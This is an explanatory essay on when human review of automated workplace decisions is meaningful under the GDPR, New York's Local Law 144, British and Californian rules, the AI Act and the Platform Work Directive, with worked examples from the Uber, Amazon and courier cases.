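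Uber argued that software did not close the accounts. The software flagged suspicious patterns, which a specialist risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated under internal protocols. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021 and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that the team's contribution was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber closed their accounts. The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers how it had reached the decisions. Later that year the district court found that Uber had not complied properly and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

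Both courts heard much the same account of the employees' role in Kraków, but they differed over how much Uber had to prove. The first court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed to these particular cases. A rule that two people must agree does not provide that evidence, because they can agree without opening the file.

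On the same day, the court ruled on requests for information made by drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips that it classed as invalid. No human took part in these deductions, and the district court had already held in 2021 that they were automated decisions. The Court of Appeal went further and applied the article to the software that allocated rides, which used profiles of drivers' earnings and a score for the probability of fraud. Each allocation has little effect on its own, but together they determine a driver's income.

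Amazon's two warehouse procedures would probably lead to different results under this approach. At Staten Island, workers could explain themselves before being penalized, unlike Uber's drivers. For the Baltimore procedure, Amazon would need evidence that supervisors actually stopped some dismissals.

American workers cannot rely on the GDPR. In addition to the GDPR, drivers and couriers in the EU have the 2024 Platform Work Directive, under which any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account ["shall be taken by a human being"](S4).

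### One thousand applicants

The Uber case had one software stage and one human stage, and every driver went through both. In hiring, software usually removes most applicants before a human sees any of them. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that for many such processes it is unclear under Article 22 whether the decision counts as made by a machine alone.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs. A program rejects 900. A recruiter reads the other 100 applications carefully, chooses five people and rejects 95. No person considered the applications of about 90% of those rejected (900 of 995), but the employer can still truthfully say that a person made every hiring decision.

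Each rejection is better treated as a separate decision, which means that software alone made 900 decisions. The alternative is to treat the choice of the five as the only decision, made by a human, with the filter as preparation. But each applicant has her own right under Article 22, and the care a recruiter takes over someone else's application does nothing for her. SCHUFA also supports treating each rejection as a decision, since the court refused to treat the score as mere preparation.

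The 2018 guidelines do not support the weak reading of the human requirement, under which the employer might argue that it is enough for people to have chosen the filter's criteria. The guidelines call for someone who can change the decision and who considers the relevant data. The manager who set the criteria last spring had never seen these applications, and so could not have considered the data in them.

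It is harder to say whether the filter significantly affected all 900 rejected applicants. With five jobs available, at least 895 of them would have been unsuccessful anyway. Suppose a recruiter who read all 1,000 applications would have hired two people from the rejected group. On one view, only those two were significantly affected, because only they lost a job, and nobody can identify them without doing the reading that the employer wanted to avoid. On the other view, losing the chance of a job is itself a significant effect. Applicants began with an average chance of 0.5%, which the filter cut to zero for 900 people and raised to 5% for the rest. Binns and Veale describe this as a choice between realised and potential effects. The recital's recruitment example fits potential effects better, since it does not depend on whether the applicant would otherwise have got the job. A rule that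 protected only two unidentifiable people would also be impossible to enforce.

The 100 applicants who reached the recruiter are better off but may still have a complaint. If she worked down the program's ranking until she had five names, no human considered the people near the bottom. If she read all 100 applications without the ranking, a human made the decision, though she still could not choose anyone the filter had removed.

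An employer might try to fix the process by having the recruiter check a random 50 of the 900 rejections. If she restores two, she learns something about how often the filter wrongly rejects people. But the other 850 applications remain unread, and those decisions are still solely automated. Reading all 900 at three minutes each would take 45 hours. The employer could instead rely on the contract exception and offer human review on request. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked for it, the recruiter would have 45 cases, which would take a little over eleven hours at fifteen minutes each.

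Automated processing can be as simple as a form that rejects anyone who ticks "no" beside "Do you have a driving licence?" For a driving job, the employer would have a good argument that the question is necessary, and a human reviewer would have little to add unless the applicant had ticked the wrong box.

The example is easier than many real processes because the filter produces a clear rejection. Suppose the program only sorts applications into those to read this week and those to read next week, and the recruiter fills all five jobs by Friday. The program has rejected nobody, and the people in the second pile have no rejection to contest until the recruiter closes the vacancies. Binns and Veale doubt that courts can find a clear and consistent rule for such cases, and the sorting example suggests they are right.

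### How much help is "substantial"?

New York City uses a different test. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The law applies only if the tool produces a "simplified output," such as a score, classification or recommendation.

The city's rules limit the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a human's conclusion. The law can therefore apply even when a recruiter takes a full part in the decision. A tool is covered if its score counts for 40% and an interview and a work sample count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. An employer can avoid the law by changing a weight, though it may never have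 written the weights down.

| Tool | GDPR Article 22 | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning filter rejects 900 applicants unread | Applies | Applies |
| Hand-written rule rejects anyone without a licence | Applies, though an exception is likely | Probably does not apply, because the rule involves no statistical model |
| Score is the heaviest factor, and a recruiter studies every application | Probably does not apply, unless she draws strongly on the score | Applies |
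| Score is one of three equal factors in a recruiter's decision | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| Software dismisses a worker who misses a target | Applies | Does not apply, because the law covers only hiring and promotion |
| Manager interprets a log of scans | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The New York test covers more of the decisions that people share with software. Employers must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law does not require a human to take part in the decision. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A broad threshold is easier to accept when it triggers an annual audit than when it requires a person to review every file.

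A threshold also works badly if employers alone decide whether they have crossed it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and the required notices from 13. Some of the others may have broken the law, while others may have concluded that their tools did not substantially assist anyone. Outsiders cannot tell which, because that depends on how recruiters use the score. The same problem would arise under Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement" or under the words "solely" and "primarily" that California's legislators have tried.

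### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including Article 22. The Commission wanted to replace the article's opening words about a right with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

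The new opening, a rule on when automation is allowed, is closer than the present wording to the prohibition that the court found in SCHUFA, and would make it clearer to employers that they need an exception. But it would also remove the statement that the affected person has a right. *The Digital Omnibus*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, treats the proposal as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

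The change to the contract exception matters more for employers. A rejected applicant can currently argue that automation was not necessary because a recruiter could have read the 900 applications in 45 hours. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording. The employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, and the applicant could still ask for human intervention, because the Commission left the safeguards in place. Human review would then come after the rejection instead of before it, and only for applicants who ask.

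The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, produced several drafts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. By May, however, the draft included an amendment to the article. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, returned to the wording of a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But in recital 38 the Council accepted the Commission's main point, that an employer may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Under the same recital, an employer choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive.

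Member states took longer than planned to agree on a text. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that the Council took the item off its agenda in late June after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors failed to adopt a text on 7 October but agreed one on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

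The agreed position is 179 pages long, and public discussion has concentrated on cookies, the definition of personal data and the training of AI. White's summary for privacy professionals, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. The position may still amend the article, and the wording the ambassadors agreed in October may differ from the May wording. An employer planning to rely on the contract exception should compare the article and recital 38 in the October document (14756/26) with the current GDPR.

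The position is not law. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Trade unions also have a stake in other parts of the package. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the present Article 22 applies, as the court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

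## What makes human involvement real

Whether Article 22 covers a dismissal often depends on how a reviewer handled the employee's file. The reviewer's involvement is real if she has the authority to change the outcome, the competence to interpret the system's output, access to other information, enough time, and no reason to fear punishment for disagreeing. No law lists all five conditions. Regulators and courts have derived them from short statutory phrases, and time and freedom from punishment have the weakest legal basis.

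### What a reviewer needs

The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines expect the reviewer to have authority, and so does Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) asks for "discretion and authority to alter the decision". This authority is of little use if nobody shows the reviewer how to use it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes a manager who gets an automatic email about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the software has picked the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change anything in the system.

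Sometimes the people overseeing a system have no such power. In 2020 Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

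The guidelines also require reviewers to be competent, and California's privacy regulations specify that they must know how to interpret and use the output. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites an Austrian court ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Suppose a recruiter interviews an applicant for an hour and decides that he lacks leadership qualities, but software has given him a nine for leadership after analysing the style of his cover letter. She may trust the score over her own impression, which is harder to explain than a number, unless she knows how the software produced it and can see that the interview is better evidence.

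Under the guidelines, the reviewer must consider all the relevant data, which can include facts the software did not have. In another Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A reviewer who sees only the clock-in times can only confirm that the worker was late, while one who can also see the worker's appointments will notice a visit to the dentist that day.

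No regulator sets a minimum review time per case, but the duty to consider all the relevant data implies having enough time to do so. The Dutch authority regards involvement as less meaningful the less time a reviewer has. It cites Ben Wagner's research on moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds to review each post that an algorithm had flagged.

Protection from punishment for reviewers who override a system has appeared in guidance but hardly at all in law. In 2019 the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident "that they will not be penalised" for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The five criteria in the ICO's 2026 draft do not include this protection.

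From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers could change a job seeker's category but rarely did, partly out of fear. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped to design the tool warned them not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* also mentions excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines as causes.

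An employer can still hold reviewers accountable for their work. It can discipline someone who approves files without opening them, but it should not discipline someone who reads a file carefully and disagrees with the system's conclusion.

### Four legal tests

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). The ICO wants reviewers to meet its criteria every time they decide about a person, before the decision takes effect, and wants employers to record how they did so. It expressly rejects the weak reading of the human requirement, under which occasional spot checks or having designed the system would be enough.

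The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, which courts will have to take into account.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A business can stay outside them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The state's privacy agency simplified and narrowed the definition of covered technology in May 2025 after broad criticism (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

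Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including most that employers use to recruit, promote, monitor, evaluate and dismiss people. Vendors must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

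These duties were due to start for employment systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22, has moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Council gave the amendment final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| | EU guidelines of 2018 | British draft guidance | California | AI Act, Article 14 |
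|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can alter the decision and has discretion | Can make or change the decision | Can disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
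| Information | All relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | No specific rule on other evidence |
| Must a person examine every case? | Yes, to stay outside Article 22 | Yes, to stay outside the rules on automated decisions | Yes, to stay outside the regulations | No, but a person must be able to step in |
| Result of failing the test | Article 22 applies | The employer must provide safeguards | Duties such as notice apply | The system breaks the Act |

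None of the four tests covers how much time a reviewer needs or protects her from punishment. An employer could write a policy that satisfies every line of the table and still assign one reviewer 400 cases a day.

The tests also differ on what information the reviewer must consider. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a personnel manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the manager looked only at the clock-in times and the employee had been at the dentist, the review would probably fail California's test, which requires the reviewer to analyse any other relevant information, and the 2018 guidelines, which ask for all relevant data. The ICO may not have meant to excuse such a narrow review, because the recruiter in its example of good practice also has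 CVs to read. Even in Britain, employers would be safer following the Californian wording.

The clocking-in system could comply with Article 14 as long as the manager was able to disregard its output, whether or not she thought about the dentist. The article therefore helps a reviewer who wants to do the job properly but does little about one who does not. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight.

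### Quasi-automation

European, British and Californian data protection rules all give employers a reason to involve a person, because their restrictions on automated decisions don't cover decisions with real human involvement. Such laws are common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions. An employer can satisfy such a rule most cheaply by hiring someone to click "approve".

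In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Wagner defined "quasi-automation" as the use of people as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise fully automated process, a definition quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). He warned that rules written for purely automated decisions would not apply once a nominal reviewer had approved the result.

Regulators interpret the rules to mean that token human involvement does not count, so quasi-automation should not let employers avoid the rules on automated decisions. An employer can still benefit from it if nobody finds out. A dismissed worker who receives a letter with a manager's name on it cannot tell whether the manager opened the file. Uber's drivers won their case in Amsterdam partly because the court expected the company to show what its reviewers had contributed, but few workers reach an appeal court.

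Employers may also overestimate the human role in their own decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how employers used automated recruitment tools. Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence suggested that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions.

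A nominal reviewer can leave a worker worse off than no reviewer. If a British employer admits that it dismissed a worker using software alone, it must explain the decision, let her make representations, have a person review the decision on request and let her contest it. The employer normally has a month to act on her request, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). If the employer presents the dismissal as a manager's decision and nobody questions that, she gets none of these safeguards under data protection law, though she may have other rights under employment law.

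British employers now have less reason to pretend that a person reviews each decision. In the EU, an employer without a real reviewer still needs one of Article 22's three exceptions. Britain has dropped that restriction for most decisions that do not use sensitive data, so an employer there can automate openly if it provides the required safeguards. If a company has thousands of applicants and two recruiters, automating openly is more honest than claiming that the recruiters considered everyone.

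The EDPS proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated. This would make nominal review much less attractive, but it is advice, not law. Regulators have found it easier to act where no human was involved. The Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over account deactivations that it found involved no human intervention, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL.

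### Seventy-two seconds a case

Suppose a system flags 400 workers in a day for possible warnings and one personnel officer reviews them all. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each case if she takes no breaks, or 63 seconds if she takes an hour of breaks.

In 72 seconds she can check that the record belongs to the right person and perhaps glance at the leave calendar, but she cannot telephone the worker. If a proper review takes fifteen minutes, she can do 32 a day, and the employer would need 12.5 people to review all 400 in a day. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes having more than one person independently examine high-stakes decisions such as disciplinary proceedings. With two reviewers for each case, the employer would need 25 people.

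A review that averages 72 seconds per case may still be real, because some cases are easy. The officer could spend 30 seconds on each of 350 simple cases and still have about six minutes for each of the other 50. That is defensible if she chooses the 50 herself after looking at all 400, but if the software chooses them, it has in effect decided the other 350.

The ICO gives an example from recruitment, where a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though he made each one with a click.

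An employer that cannot afford 12.5 reviewers can flag fewer workers. The number of cases it can review properly in a day is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each works, divided by the minutes a case needs. Two reviewers working 480 minutes each, at fifteen minutes a case, can handle 64, so the employer should set its thresholds to flag about 64 workers a day. It would overlook some lapses that it now punishes, but that seems a minor loss if every warning is examined. This does not work in recruitment, because the employer doesn't control how many people apply.

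Targets can undo all of this. The Dutch authority warns employers about requiring a minimum number of assessments a day. The EDPS checklist instead calls for a maximum workload per shift and for reviewers to do no other tasks while reviewing. Who sets a reviewer's targets also matters. A line manager may know about the worker's dentist appointment but also have a production target that makes him impatient with absences. A personnel officer is more independent but knows less about the worker. One sensible arrangement is for the manager to supply the facts and the personnel officer to decide.

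### Evidence before the score

People tend to hold on to the first information they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who first reads that someone is a "potential fraudster" will read the rest of the file with that in mind. The Dutch authority also warns that showing a risk score in red can imply guilt. Amazon's idle-time tool had a similar problem because it directed managers to the "top offender" before they had spoken to anyone.

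An employer can instead have the reviewer judge the case before she sees the output, which the Dutch authority calls cognitive forcing:

1. The reviewer reads the underlying records and the worker's explanation, without the score or the proposed penalty.
2. She writes down a provisional decision.
3. The software shows her its output and the main factors behind it.
4. She makes a final decision and gives her reasons.

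This takes longer than approving a recommendation, but it produces useful evidence. Suppose she provisionally cancels 60 of 400 warnings, then sees the system's output and cancels only 20 of those 60. An auditor can read the 40 files on which she changed her mind and check whether she learned something from the output or simply deferred to it.

In disciplinary cases, the reviewer knows that the software flagged every worker in her queue, even if the employer hides the scores. The employer could mix in some workers whom the software did not flag, as the Dutch authority suggests for keeping reviewers alert. But if it added 100 of them to the 400 flagged workers, she could assume that every case was flagged and be right four times in five. Making the odds even would take 400 unflagged workers, which would double the work and mean examining the conduct of 400 people whom nobody had accused of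 anything. Judging cases before seeing the score is more practical in recruitment, where a recruiter can read a random batch of applications before she sees how the software ranked them.

The reviewer also needs to be able to decide without the software, because someone who cannot reach a decision from the evidence alone cannot tell when the system is wrong. The EDPS checklist includes testing this ability periodically.

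### Recording agreement as well as disagreement

The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse every override, because the records can reveal faults in the system as well as favouritism among reviewers. But recording only overrides can discourage reviewers from making them, as it did in Poland. If a reviewer has to explain herself only when she disagrees with the system, agreeing is easier and safer.

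Employers can avoid this by asking for a reason whether the reviewer confirms or cancels a warning. Before confirming one, she should have to write a sentence about what she checked and why the penalty is fair. At one minute a sentence, 32 cases would take her about half an hour a day. Reviewers may start pasting in the same sentence, but an auditor can easily spot this sign of nominal review.

A useful log records what the reviewer saw, the system's output, her provisional and final decisions, her reasons, any other information she consulted and how long she took. The EDPS suggests sampling these logs, for instance 10% of them, across different kinds of outcome. An auditor who reads only the overrides will miss the cases in which the reviewer should have disagreed with the system but did not.

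The Dutch Data Protection Authority cautions that monitoring can make reviewers reluctant to question an algorithm. Employers can reduce that risk by telling reviewers what the logs are for and by acting on what the logs show. If several reviewers override the system for the same reason, the employer should change the system so that reviewers don't have to keep correcting the same fault by hand.

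### What an override rate can hide

The override rate means little unless managers and regulators also know how often the system is wrong. They want a single number that shows whether review is real, and this one is the easiest to calculate. The table gives four invented examples of 400 cases each.

| Situation | System's errors | Errors corrected | Sound outputs overturned | Override rate | Errors after review |
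|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good system | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor system | 80 | 8 | 0 | 2% | 72 |
| Careful reviewer, poor system | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Reviewer who overrides one case in five at random | 80 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 128 |

The override rate alone does not show how well people review a system's decisions. A 2% rate can come from excellent review of a good system or from a reviewer who misses nine errors in ten. A reviewer who never opens a file can have the same 20% rate as a careful one, while leaving more errors than the system made alone. A target for overrides would make the rate even less useful, since reviewers could meet it by cancelling warnings at random.

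In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated where reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. A reviewer who overrode the system only 1% of the time but kept good notes could therefore still meet the standard. In its 2026 draft, the ICO advises employers to watch for frequent reversals of automated decisions that people challenge, because such reversals may point to a fault in the system. In the EDPS's stricter view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is unfit for use until it is fixed.

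An employer can learn more by planting errors in the reviewer's queue. It might add 20 cases with known mistakes, such as a record attached to the wrong worker or an approved absence counted against the worker. The inattentive reviewer in the table, who corrects one error in ten, would catch about two of them, and the careful reviewer would catch all 20. The cases must be fictitious so that no real worker gets a warning as part of the test.

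Planted cases test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, and reviewers can spot a wrong name more easily than an unfair rule. The employer should also have a second person decide a random sample of real cases, including some in which the first reviewer agreed with the system. The second person should not see the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. When the two people disagree, someone has to reread the file and find out why.

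## The stages at which a person can be involved

Even a reviewer with enough time, authority and evidence can deal only with the cases that reach her. If the software uses a badly chosen threshold, it will keep proposing the same kind of warning, and she will keep cancelling it, until someone at another stage changes the threshold.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic management*, describe four positions around "the loop", an engineering term for the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces decisions:

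- Before the loop, workers' representatives discuss a system with the employer before it introduces or changes it.
- In the loop, a person takes the individual decision.
- After the loop, a person reviews a decision because the worker asked.
- Above the loop, people assess the system's effects across many decisions.

The paper offers legislators a blueprint of eight proposals, four of which correspond to these positions. The EU adopted several parts of the blueprint in the Platform Work Directive, according to the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*.

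To compare how much human work each stage requires, suppose a delivery platform has 1,000 couriers in one country. In a year, its software assigns a million orders and proposes 300 suspensions.

### Before the loop

People at this stage can change almost anything, including what the system measures, what follows from a score and whether the employer buys the system. The telecoms company BT involved its repair workers, among others, in designing the software that would assign their jobs. Adams-Prassl reports in *Regulating AI at Work*, the blueprint's 2026 policy version, that BT made the savings it had hoped for. He also reports that the workers kept a say in their schedules and could still deal with unforeseen events.

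BT built its own software, but most employers buy theirs, so their workers have no access to the designers. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors argue that employers usually customise a product before they use it, and can consult workers then. Although Microsoft cannot ask every workplace how Teams should work, an employer can ask its own staff which of the program's productivity-monitoring features to switch on. The five-minute gap time at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse was a setting of this kind.

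The blueprint also cites a 2021 industry survey in which 88% of 1,250 American employers had dismissed workers after introducing monitoring software. This finding helps explain why workers want a say before employers introduce the software, although it does not show that the software led to the dismissals, since many employers dismiss somebody in any given year.

Nobody at this stage can consider the individual cases that the system will later judge. Couriers' representatives may know that satellite positioning is unreliable between tall buildings, but they can't predict which courier will lose his account because of it.

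If ten people attend six two-hour meetings, consultation takes 120 working hours, and the employer must also pay any outside expert. The cost would be about the same for an employer with 10,000 couriers. An employer may worry more about the delay, but according to the blueprint, finding a fault before launch is cheaper than investigating it afterwards.

How much representatives can change depends on whether they have a right to consultation or to co-determination. An employer that only has to consult them must listen but can then go ahead, while co-determination means it needs their agreement. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, already have co-determination rights over technical equipment designed to monitor conduct or performance, as Parekh and Bell explain in *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing from the employers' law firm Littler. Adams and Wenckebach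 (2023) argue in *Collective regulation of algorithmic management* that software-managed workplaces in particular need extensive rights of this kind, because of the power the software gives employers.

Couriers may have no works council to exercise those rights. On 28 January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app was not an "establishment" and so could not have its own works council. The court reasoned that control through an app does not replace the organisational leadership that the law requires. Some of the workers most closely managed by software therefore lack the body that could negotiate about it. In Ireland, employers often do not recognise unions, and Barry Reynolds, a partner at Littler Ireland quoted by Parekh and Bell, expects many businesses there to simply inform workers directly.

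### In the loop

A person in the loop can stop an unfair decision before it does any harm, but the blueprint would require one only for the termination of employment. It describes dismissal as uniquely harmful. It also notes that the law already has to identify when a dismissal happens, to settle pay and notice, so it is clear which decision the human must take. Finally, the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR leave some doubt about whether an employer may automate a dismissal, and a specific ban would remove that doubt.

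They keep the list short because they expect people who have to approve too many decisions to review them only nominally. At the delivery platform, for example, deciding 300 suspensions at 40 minutes each would take 200 hours a year. Approving a million order assignments at one minute each would take almost 16,700 hours, or about ten full-time employees, and a minute isn't long enough to learn much about an order.

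Adams-Prassl made the same point in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, a 2023 blog post for the Institute for the Future of Work, writing that forcing a human into every point of the loop "may well be counterproductive". By 2025 he was asking whether there should be a general right to a human decision. He suggested replacing broad bans with targeted ones, such as a ban on automated dismissal, and relying elsewhere on people before, after and above the loop.

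A rule that requires human judgment only at dismissal can apply too late, because a dismissal often rests on earlier warnings. If software issued a worker's first and final warnings, and one more lapse means dismissal, the manager has little left to decide. The requirement works only if the manager can reopen the earlier warnings and cancel any that were wrong.

She also sees one case at a time. If six employees each decide 50 suspensions a year, and the software flags couriers in one district at twice the usual rate, each employee sees only a few extra cases from that district and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

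### After the loop

The blueprint would let a worker demand a written explanation, discuss the facts with someone competent and authorised, and have a person review the decision and correct it if it was wrong. It would apply to decisions that software only supported as well as those it made alone.

Suppose a worker gets a formal warning because of a low performance score. The score may rest on wrong data, in which case the employer should correct the data and recalculate the score. The GDPR gives her a right to have the data corrected, but lawyers disagree about whether the employer must then make the decision again. Alternatively, the data may be right but the criteria unsuitable, as when a system measures speed in a job where care matters more. A reviewer who can only check the data will miss this problem. The 2026 version of the blueprint puts more emphasis on unsuitable criteria, and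 calls the proposal a right to accurate employment decisions based on valid processes.

If 90 of the 300 suspended couriers ask for a review and each review takes an hour and a half, the platform spends 135 hours a year on reviews. That is less time than a person in the loop would need, partly because couriers bear some of the burden by going without work while they wait.

When a person reviews decisions only on request, workers who don't ask get no review. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or around 15% of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and it cannot show how many of the other deactivated workers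 had also done nothing wrong but gave up or found another app.

### Above the loop

People above the loop can find faults that no individual case reveals. The blueprint proposes an annual impact assessment covering pay, working time, health and safety, access to work and contractual status. Workers' representatives would help identify the risks. The employer would publish a version without trade secrets and give the full text to the representatives and regulators.

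Publishing the impact assessment matters because the employer is assessing itself. The GDPR already requires an assessment for risky data processing, but the employer can keep it private, and the duty may not cover every system used to manage workers. An employer that has to show its figures to a union will find it harder to leave out unfavourable ones.

These assessors see rates but may not know the reasons behind them. They might learn that the software suspends couriers in one district twice as often as elsewhere, without learning that roadworks have closed half the streets there. Their findings also come months or years after the first courier lost his account, so they can protect later couriers but do not usually restore his income.

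Like consultation, an assessment takes about the same time however many workers the system covers. An assessment that takes 200 hours works out to twelve minutes per courier for the platform, but ten hours per courier for a firm with 20. Small employers make few serious decisions, so having a person consider each one may take them less time than an assessment.

### One suspended account

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, provides for human involvement at all four stages. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website. Most of its rules on algorithmic management apply to both employees and self-employed workers.

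Suppose the delivery platform introduces software to detect stolen orders. It flags any courier who marks three deliveries as complete more than 200 metres from the customer's address. One courier, an employee, has been delivering to a street closed by roadworks, so his customers meet him at the corner. If his country's law copies the Directive's minimum requirements, the case could run as follows.

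| Date | What happens | What the Directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The platform proposes the software | It must inform and consult the couriers' representatives. Because it has more than 250 workers in the country, it must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert if they need one |
| 8 February 2027 | It finishes a data protection impact assessment | It must ask couriers and their representatives for their views, and give the representatives the result |
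| 1 March 2027 | The software starts running | Couriers must already know in writing what data it uses, how much the main factors count and what can lead to suspension |
| 3 May 2027 | The software flags the courier, and an employee suspends his account | A human being must take the decision. The courier must have written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| 6 May 2027 | He explains the roadworks to a contact person | The platform must provide one with the competence, training and authority for the role |
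| 10 May 2027 | He asks for a review | He or a representative can do this |
| 17 May 2027 | Two weeks have passed since the suspension | Last day to correct a decision that infringed his rights |
| 24 May 2027 | Two weeks have passed since his request | Last day for a written, reasoned reply |
| 1 March 2029 | The software has run for two years | The platform must have evaluated its effects by now, with the representatives taking part |

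The platform has two weeks from the courier's request to reply, but Article 11 also requires it to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, takes this to mean the original decision. On that reading, the time to correct the suspension ends a week before the reply is due. A court might instead count from the decision on the review. A courier can avoid the problem by requesting a review on the day of the suspension, so that both periods end on 17 May.

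The Directive does not require the platform to keep his account open in the meantime. If he earns €90 a day and works Monday to Friday, he loses €900 by 17 May and €1,350 by 24 May. Reopening the account does not repay this. The Directive separately requires governments to ensure that people can get adequate compensation when a platform infringes their rights, but he may have to bring a claim for it.

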